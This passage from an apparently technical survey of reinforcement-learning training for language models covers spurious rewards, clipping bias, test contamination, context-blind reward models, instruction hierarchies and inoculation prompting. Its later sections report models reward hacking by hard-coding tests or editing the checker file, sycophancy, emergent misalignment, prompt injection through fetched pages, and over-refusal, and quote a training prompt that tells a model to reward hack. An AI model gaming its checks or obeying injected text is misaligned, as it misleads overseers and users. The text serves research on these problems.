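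Some of those ways of answering are just output formats. Wang and colleagues say that correcting the format may account for most of the gain from training on some problems, and for a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset. They think training on the wind problem adds something beyond format. Training on the geometry problem also helped outside mathematics, raising accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

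The effect is smaller outside the Qwen mathematics models. Training on the wind problem alone raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% for the full dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised the average from 17.5% to 19.0%, compared with 19.8%. The single problem again came close to the full dataset, but the full dataset itself added only 2.3 points.

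### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept thousands of training problems and changed the reward rule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH500, with GRPO for 300 steps.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the base model's majority answer | 27.1 |
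| its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right ones, and that a response earns a reward only if it contains an answer the checking program can read. Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information, yet training on them still gave gains of 15–20 points when the probability of a reward was changed from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. With a probability of zero, performance did not change.

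Other models did not benefit in this way. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models either did not improve or got worse with random rewards. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models, it worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the Llama or OLMo models.

They traced part of the difference to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pre-training. In 65% of its responses, the model writes Python code and then predicts the output, though it cannot run the code. It is right 60.9% of the time when it does this and 28.0% when it doesn't. Coin-flip training raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. With the accuracy of each kind of response unchanged, this increase would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, to 59.5%. It therefore explains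 roughly half of the 21.4 points.

A prompt can produce much of the same effect, but strengthening a habit helps only if the model is good at it. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Why the expected gradient is zero

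A coin flip should not strengthen any habit. For one prompt x and a group of G responses, the unclipped GRPO gradient is

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of response yᵢ. Hold the responses fixed and average over the coin flips. Every response faces the same kind of coin, so all G responses have the same expected advantage. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so that common value must be zero. Therefore

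E[g] = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ E(Aᵢ | y₁, …, y_G) · ∇log π(yᵢ|x) ] = 0

This holds for any coin probability, prompt and policy. Shao and colleagues make the same point by noting that if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

Although the updates from random rewards average to zero, each batch still moves the policy in a random direction, and these movements have second-order effects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, whichever response is correct, random rewards tend to make a policy with two possible responses more deterministic if its more likely response has a probability below 0.824, and less deterministic if the probability is above that.

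### How clipping creates a bias

GRPO usually splits a large set of sampled responses into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. By the later updates, the policy has moved away from the version that generated the responses. Let w be a token's current probability divided by its probability under that earlier version. To keep updates small, GRPO maximizes

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

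where the clip function limits w to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. Once a token has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours, it stops contributing to the gradient. It still contributes if its advantage favours moving back.

| Token's ratio w | Gradient in w if A > 0 | Gradient in w if A < 0 | Average over coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1−ε | A | 0 | +μ |
| Between the limits | A | A | 0 |
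| Above 1+ε | 0 | A | −μ |

Here μ is half the average size of the advantage. In the table, the coin flip is assumed to be independent of w, which is reasonable when other responses caused the earlier updates. On average, clipping then pulls a token's probability back towards its earlier value whenever it moves outside the limits.

This pull is not symmetric for high-probability tokens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85 and ε = 0.2. Its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the token up. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can pull it back from either side. The upward bias applies to every token with a probability above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, so tokens that were already very likely become more likely.

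Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. Two allowed only one update per set of responses, so w was always 1. Coin-flip rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping. When clipping was removed, they gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some random seeds improved by chance.

Chen and colleagues got the opposite result using the same model and similar settings. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped term is at least 17 times as large as the correction for clipping.

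That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the correction always pushed in the same direction, it would make up for being 17 times smaller after about 300 updates. The conflicting runs are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation. Both groups saw large differences between runs without clipping, and it would take many more such runs to establish how often they improve.

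Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision and added that the large gains Qwen models make with random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5's training data contained MATH500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, released in May 2025, neither model completed any problem exactly.

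This is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's pre-training data, since Llama would also do well if the endings were easy to guess. It doesn't show that memorization caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in anyone's training data, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions and practically none on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model.

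Besides being newer than MATH500, the new test consists of bare calculations with answers to many decimal places, where writing code without running it may help less. The 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions make a closer comparison, because they share a format and only the 2025 problems postdate the models' training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised its 2024 score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, but the pattern fits contamination well.

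Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues report that memorized answers consist largely of high-probability tokens, which clipping makes even more probable. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability near 0.5, and clipping does not raise it. In this account, clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which are correct on MATH500 because the model has memorized the answers.

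*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the network where this retrieval happens. It counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. That may be useful for studying how retrieval works, but it assumes that memorization caused the improvement, so it can't help show that it did.

### Starting scores that are too low

Some of the improvement may be due to a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on incomplete problems (53.6%) than on complete ones in Shao and colleagues' experiment (49.4%) because the prompts differed. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which marks who is speaking, substantially lowers the scores of Qwen base models. After training, the scores largely returned to what the untrained model achieves without the template.

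*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post that accompanies Shao and colleagues' paper, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as coin-flip training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize such results more generally. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that requires no training.

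### Confidence and model strength

Chen and colleagues found that greater confidence doesn't fully explain why random rewards can improve a model's accuracy. With clipping, training on coin-flip rewards lowered entropy, which made the model more confident, but without clipping it raised entropy. Accuracy could improve in both cases. Greater confidence also helps only when the model's most common answers are right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

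Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more from coin-flip rewards. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses' rewards would exceed the group mean by a total of n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues define the damage from coin-flip rewards as the part of this total that the correct responses lose, and show that it shrinks as n grows beyond half the group.

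But the expected damage is also n(G − n)/G, which is everything the correct responses would gain from accurate rewards. With 12 correct responses out of 16, accurate rewards would give them a total of 3, and coin flips take away all 3 on average. A stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The standard deviation of the loss does shrink, from 1.0 with 8 correct responses to 0.87 with 12 and 0.48 with 15. This explains why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why their accuracy goes up.

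One of their experiments used a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards raised its MATH500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable around step 150. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

Chen and colleagues also take this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not show similar gains. That result shows at most that contamination alone is not enough to produce them. They acknowledge that both the Llama base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH500, so the experiment doesn't show that random rewards work without contamination. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and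 attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

### What a bandit model can explain

The one-problem result fits fairly easily into the contextual bandit framework. Sampling bounds give no useful guarantee for a single prompt, but they are only sufficient conditions, so a model can generalize without meeting them. If the base model already has the skills to solve most of the problems, and the useful change is a habit that applies to all of them, one prompt can be enough to select that habit. In bandit terms, the prior is strong and there is little left to learn. Suppose training raises the probability of a good habit from 0.5 to 0.99 on the wind problem. With a feature overlap of 0.6, the strategy formula of Cheng and colleagues predicts that the probability rises to 0.94 on another problem.

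The coin-flip reward has an expected value of 0.5 for every response to every prompt, so the KL-regularized optimum is the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Without a KL penalty, all policies have the same expected reward. More prompts or more samples would not change this. A strong prior explains why the model can produce good responses, but not why training on noise should favour them. The measured gain has to come from the algorithm, chance or the way researchers measured the starting score. The same is true of the 27 points that Wang and colleagues gained from an entropy bonus alone.

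Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families and comparing them with random and format rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 7.7 points higher on MATH500 after training with correct rewards than after training with random ones. The two kinds of training may improve performance in different ways, so this difference doesn't exactly measure what the model learned from correct rewards. With correct rewards, for example, the share of responses containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

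## System prompts and user instructions that change the correct answer

A reward can go wrong by ignoring part of the prompt, because the right answer to a question often depends on the text around it. If a recipe app's system prompt asks for ounces, the correct answer to the rice question changes from 750 g to about 26.5 oz. If the user adds "one line only", an answer with full working becomes a bad response.

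### Instructions as part of the prompt

We can write the prompt as x = (s, u, q), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's instruction and q is the question. The reward r(x, y) for the same response y can then change when s or u changes. In the closed-form optimum, a question about rice with the instruction "use ounces" and the same question with "use grams" are two different prompts, each with its own best policy. A contextual bandit can therefore express any visible instruction, meaning one that both the policy and the scoring procedure receive as input.

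Even when an instruction changes the correct answer, a model may not learn to follow it. Twenty binary choices, such as metric or imperial and formal or casual, combine in about a million ways for any single question. The 48,000 problems that Cheng and colleagues used for training could cover fewer than 5% of those combinations, so the model's behaviour on the rest depends on transfer through shared parameters.

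### A reward model that can't see the instruction

Suppose 80% of operators (the businesses that deploy the model) write "Keep answers short" in the system prompt, and 20% write "Explain in full". Labelers compare a short response with a long one and always choose the one the operator asked for. A reward model can learn both rules if its input includes the system prompt. If it is given only the question, it fits the overall 80% win rate for short responses by scoring them log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than long ones for every operator.

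The policy does receive the system prompt as input. Suppose the reference policy produces the length each operator requests 90% of the time. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a short response by exp(1.39/β), whether the operator requested short or long responses.

| Policy | Short-answer operators satisfied | Long-answer operators satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 90% | 90% |
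| Optimum at β = 1 | 97% | 69% | 92% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 99% | 36% | 87% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 100% | 0.001% | 80% |

At β = 1 the average goes up, so a developer who tracks only the average would think training had worked. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because 1.39 is the value that unlimited data of this kind would give.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean any information that affects labelers' choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the example above, the operator's instruction is hidden context. A labeler's identity or the criterion they applied can also be hidden context.

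They prove that a reward model fitted to such comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. It is the average probability that a response beats another response y′ from the set Y of possible responses:

BC(y) = (1/|Y|) · Σ_{y′} P(labelers prefer y to y′)

A response ties with itself, which counts as one half. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Fitting then adjusts each score until the response's predicted wins over all opponents match its observed wins, apart from a small regularization term, so responses with more wins get higher scores.

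The majority's favourite has the higher Borda count when there are only two responses, but it may not rank first when there are more, because the count depends on which other responses are in the comparisons. If we add four rambling answers to the example, everyone prefers the long answer to the rambling ones, but the 20% who want detail prefer the rambling ones to the short answer. The short answer's Borda count is then (0.5 + 5 × 0.8)/6 = 0.75, and the long answer's is (0.5 + 0.2 + 4 × 1)/6 ≈ 0.78. The long answer ranks first, although 80% of labelers still prefer the short one.

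Borda counts also don't reflect how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 50. If 80% of users are high-income, mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons. If low-income users gained only 1 unit, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.6 units, yet the comparison results would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average utility.

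One test of the idea used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. It also used pairs of responses collected for jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. A reward model fitted only to the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of these pairs, one fitted only to the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one fitted to both in 25.1%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful of two responses only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

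Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response, which is wide when the two criteria disagree. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range lowered the jailbreak figure to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. They tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on either one.

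### Reward models that read the instruction and ignore it

A more direct repair is to write the context down and give it to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show what this can achieve by splitting the reward model's error in two. Let Δ_z be the true difference in utility between two responses in context z, let p(z|x) be the probability of that context given the prompt, and put hats on the model's estimates. The error is then at most

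Σ_z p(z|x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|

The first sum is the error in scoring responses when the context is known, and the second is the error in estimating how likely each context is. If 80% of operators value a short answer 1 point more than a long one and the rest value it 1 point less, the true average difference is 0.6. A reward model that scores both cases correctly but treats them as equally common estimates a difference of 0, and all of the 0.6 error comes from the second sum. Giving the reward model the instruction removes that sum if the model can use it.

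To test whether reward models can take context into account, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 paired examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. For example, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft is better if the context calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if it calls for economic impact. The context is either a short criterion or a description of the user's situation. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models judged correctly. The last column shows results on another group's dataset, which uses system prompts as the context.

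| Model | No context | Criterion | Situation | Other group's system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

The fine-tuned model had trained on examples like those in the middle columns, so its gain of about 11 points in the last column is better evidence that it learned to use context in general.

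Pitis and colleagues then took human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and added an instruction to reward poor responses. Without the instruction, the Mistral reward model agreed with the human choice 77.6% of the time. If it had reversed its judgements as instructed, agreement would have dropped to about 22%. Instead, agreement dropped only to 64.8%. Fine-tuning the model on reversals lowered it to 51.8%, which is no better than guessing. A policy trained against such a reward model would lose reward on most prompts by obeying the instruction.

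Some facts about a user never appear in the prompt, but a model may be able to infer them from the user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as the users in five profiles would. Their fine-tuned reward model correctly predicted 52.8% of these choices with no profile, 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real users are probably harder to summarize than these simulated ones, because GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles from them.

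### When instructions conflict

If the operator asks for ounces and the user asks for grams, the reward needs a rule for which instruction takes priority. Wallace and colleagues proposed such a rule, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes it as requiring the model to obey the more trusted source, with system messages ranked above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the hierarchy from three levels to five, reports that Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF.

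Under this rule, the reward depends on where a sentence appears as well as on what it means. "Answer only in French" changes the correct answer if it is in the system prompt, but it should not if it is on a web page the model has fetched. An attacker who plants instructions in such a page is attempting a prompt injection, which succeeds if the model treats the page's text as a command. The bandit formalism can easily represent this distinction by including in x a label for the source of each piece of text.

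Measuring and training the behaviour is harder. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates a model's ability to follow an instruction from its choice of which instruction to follow. A model that answers in grams when the operator asked for another unit may have given the user's instruction priority, or it may have failed to convert the units. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) note in *IH-Challenge* that models can also learn to refuse too much, which avoids obeying the wrong instruction but doesn't resolve the conflict.

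Guo and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on a dataset built to avoid these problems, and an adversary generated new conflicts during training. Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Some of the benchmarks resemble the training data, so the average doesn't show how much the model improved on unfamiliar conflicts.

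Training sets can miss whole types of conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals and constraints. They found no conflicts between two goals in the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. In such a conflict, a system prompt might say to translate the user's message while the user asks for a summary of it. Adding examples of these conflicts improved two open models on a wide range of real-world tasks that were not in the training data. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out that current methods rank sources by a few role labels fixed during training, while an agent may receive text from many sources with different levels of trust.

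Trained instruction hierarchies also fail in practice. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites three evaluations of proprietary models in which the priority of system messages was brittle, and notes that a model can give too much weight to the user's request.

### A user's stated belief

A user might write, "I need 3 kg of rice for 10 people, right?" The correct answer is still 750 g, whatever the user believes. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with such mistaken beliefs. A reward model encourages it when the score depends on the user's belief, which should be irrelevant.

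Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the closed-form optimum to work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Let a be the probability that the reference policy agrees with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that agree, and m₀ the average over those that don't. At the optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

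Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. At β = 0.5, the agreement rate doubles to 40%. If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the rate rises to 2.7%, so a model that already gives its own answer a high probability will still usually give that answer.

With a strong KL penalty, whether training makes the model agree more or less often depends on which kind of response, agreement or correction, has the higher average score. With a weak penalty, a few responses with exceptionally high scores can determine the result instead. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 1. Agreeing responses then average only 0.1. Training with β = 0.5 lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 13%, but training with β = 0.1 raises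 it to 79%. Best-of-N sampling with the same rewards shows a similar pattern, with 8% agreement for 4 samples and 87% for 100. A developer who checks only the reward model's average scores, or only the policy after light training, could miss the problem.

Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores to labelers who favour responses that agree with the user. (Training on users' own approval, covered in a later section, has a similar weakness.) In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to prevent an increase in agreement. For a single prompt, the penalty is β · log(m₁/m₀), or about 0.27 in the last example at β = 0.1. It should apply only when the user is wrong, so the training pipeline has to identify which beliefs are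 false.

### Losing the ability to follow an instruction

Steerability is a model's ability to take a particular perspective when a prompt asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured how training towards one perspective affects steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions with two options, one for each side of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They then tested the copies with neutral prompts and with prompts that explicitly asked for one side or the other.

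Supervised fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 choose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first epoch. With more training, the models also stopped following requests for the other side, even on topics outside the training data. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had the same effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The models kept following these requests for longer in written answers than in multiple-choice answers. Some could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped picking its option, but further training reduced this ability too.

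Most of the failures were not refusals. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models to recognize which of the two options matched a described perspective, and the models usually got this wrong on the questions where steering failed. They then fine-tuned the final Llama checkpoints, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, only on recognition questions. Both abilities rose above 90% after a few updates, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks.

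The fast recovery suggests that training made the ability hard to use but did not destroy it. As in the two-label experiment of Barzdukas and colleagues, the training signal favoured one behaviour and did not reward the model for preserving its response to a different instruction. Developers train deployed models on many objectives at once, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that these models lose steerability to this extent.

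They also propose a way to keep the default itself from becoming one-sided. The developer chooses a target share for each perspective and adds a penalty, with strength κ, for diverging from those shares. At the optimum, each perspective's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) · (target share)^α, with α = κ/(κ + β)

If ordinary RLHF favours short answers 16 to 1, the target ratio is 4 to 1, and κ equals β, the result is 8 to 1. In a preliminary test, the default moved towards its target, but Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

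### Requesting the unwanted response during training

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction to control what a model learns from flawed training data. Suppose the data contain programs that hard-code the answer to the one visible test. Hard-coding is cheating if the prompt says "Write this function", but it is correct if the prompt says "Write code that passes only this test". The developer adds the second instruction to the training prompts and leaves it out in deployment.

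In bandit terms, the developer has replaced each training prompt x with another prompt x′. Inoculation is useful only if the programming skill transfers from x′ to x and most of the cheating does not.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) explains this by how surprising the training data are. If the model would write Spanish with probability 0.001, a Spanish training example has a loss of 6.9 and produces a large update. If the system prompt raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.1 and the model has little left to learn about Spanish.

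GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English and often in capitals. When they instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A training prompt that described the model as malicious greatly reduced this general misbehaviour in three settings, but the models still learned the narrow fault and continued to write insecure code.

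A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method in four settings: hard-coded programs, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. In the sycophancy setting, the user in every training example proposed a correct solution, and the model praised it before working through the problem. Because agreeing with the user and checking the solution led to the same verdict in these examples, the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Training prompts that asserted the user was correct mostly reduced this, but usually also slightly lowered accuracy on the trained task.

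Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Exact wording can matter a great deal. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

The meaning of the training prompt clearly matters, since both groups found that unrelated instructions worked much worse or not at all. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites later work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, which would tie what the model learns to that prompt regardless of its meaning.

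### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on existing responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so an instruction to cheat also leads to more cheating that can be rewarded. For example, a prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and a statement that doing so is helpful in this training run. If every response in a group cheats successfully, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO, including how to solve the problem honestly.

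*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation with other remedies for cheating. In its task, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that checks its answer. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model cheated on 96.3% of problems.

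With inoculation, cheating almost disappeared once the instruction was removed, but the share of problems the model really solved dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced cheating, but the stricter version eliminated honest solutions. Penalizing detected cheating preserved more of the model's ability. Removing the cheating examples before the first fine-tuning stage worked best, with almost no cheating and about 78% of problems solved. This requires a reliable way to identify those examples, which developers who turn to inoculation may not have.

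Africa and Holmes report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied inoculation to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. They also cite Anthropic's risk reports, saying that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Its use in production doesn't show how much protection it gave. On the coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated at rates of 23% to 45% under four system prompts, with uncertainties of 10 to 17 points. Without any intervention, the rate under the training prompt was 49.8%.

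### Bringing the behaviour back

After inoculation, a suitable prompt can still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which was not used in training, still triggered general misbehaviour in inoculated models. Africa and Holmes tested a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. When they prompted the models with the training instruction, between 12% and 32% of the answers were misaligned in the informative cases.

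Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, then removed the token before deployment. With this method, Qwen trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when the English instruction was typed, down from 32%. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could also find a prompt that restored the behaviour in two of the three models. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

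In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of such a token before fine-tuning, using documents about AI systems that misbehave only when the token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. When the token was absent, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with no intervention. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompt also raised misalignment even when the token was absent.

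## Conversations and tasks with several turns

System prompts and user instructions are in place before the model responds. In a conversation, the prompt also includes the model's earlier responses and the user's replies.

Developers usually fit conversations into the bandit framework by training only the last response. If the user's messages are x₁, …, x_H and the model's responses are y₁, …, y_H, the prompt is the whole transcript up to x_H and the action is y_H. Single-turn training code then works unchanged. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) object that the transcripts come from another policy and that the reward for one response ignores its effect on later turns.

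### Histories from another policy

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. Suppose the assistant asks a clarifying question in 10% of the conversations in a dataset. A model trained on the last turns of these conversations fails on 30% of those with a clarifying question and 2% of the others, so its failure rate on the dataset is 4.8%. If the model asks a clarifying question in 90% of its own conversations, its failure rate in use is 27.2%. Collecting more conversations like those in the dataset is an inefficient remedy, because nine in ten contain no clarifying question.

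### When a guess looks better than a question

Suppose a user asks, "How much rice do I need for 10 people?" The answer is 750 g for a main course and 500 g for a side dish, and the two are equally likely. A guess is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If the model asks which the user means, it then answers correctly 90% of the time, but the extra turn lowers the reward by 0.1, so the expected reward of asking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

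A rater who sees only the first response compares a guessed amount of rice with a question that contains no answer. If the rater scores the guess 0.5 and the question 0, training with β = 0.5 would lower a 30% probability of asking to 14%.

The value of asking also depends on the model's later behaviour. If the model succeeded less than 60% of the time after the user's reply, guessing would be better. A reward for the first turn therefore can't be correct for every policy, and it can go out of date as the policy changes.

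### Training on the model's own conversations

The method of Gao and colleagues, REFUEL, treats the conversation as an MDP in which the state is the transcript so far, the action is a whole response, and the user's reply produces the next state. (The token-level MDP, by contrast, has deterministic transitions.) Each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick a turn at random and let the current model π_t talk to a user, usually a simulated one, up to that turn. Call the transcript s.
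2. Sample two responses to s, y and y′.
3. Let the current model continue both conversations to the end, and score each complete conversation with a reward model.
4. Fit the new policy π so that the following quantity predicts the first conversation's score minus the second's:

(1/η) · ( log [π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)] − log [π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s)] )

The formula comes from the KL-regularized optimum, with the current model as the reference and the expected final score as the reward. As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same transcript cancels Z. A single difference in final scores is noisy because the user's replies vary, but least squares fits the average difference, which is correct.

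In the rice example, the average difference is 0.3 in favour of asking. With η = 2 (β = 0.5), one exact round multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 and raises the probability from 30% to 44%. If the values stay the same, ten rounds raise it to 99%.

Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy by at most an amount of order

H/√T + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

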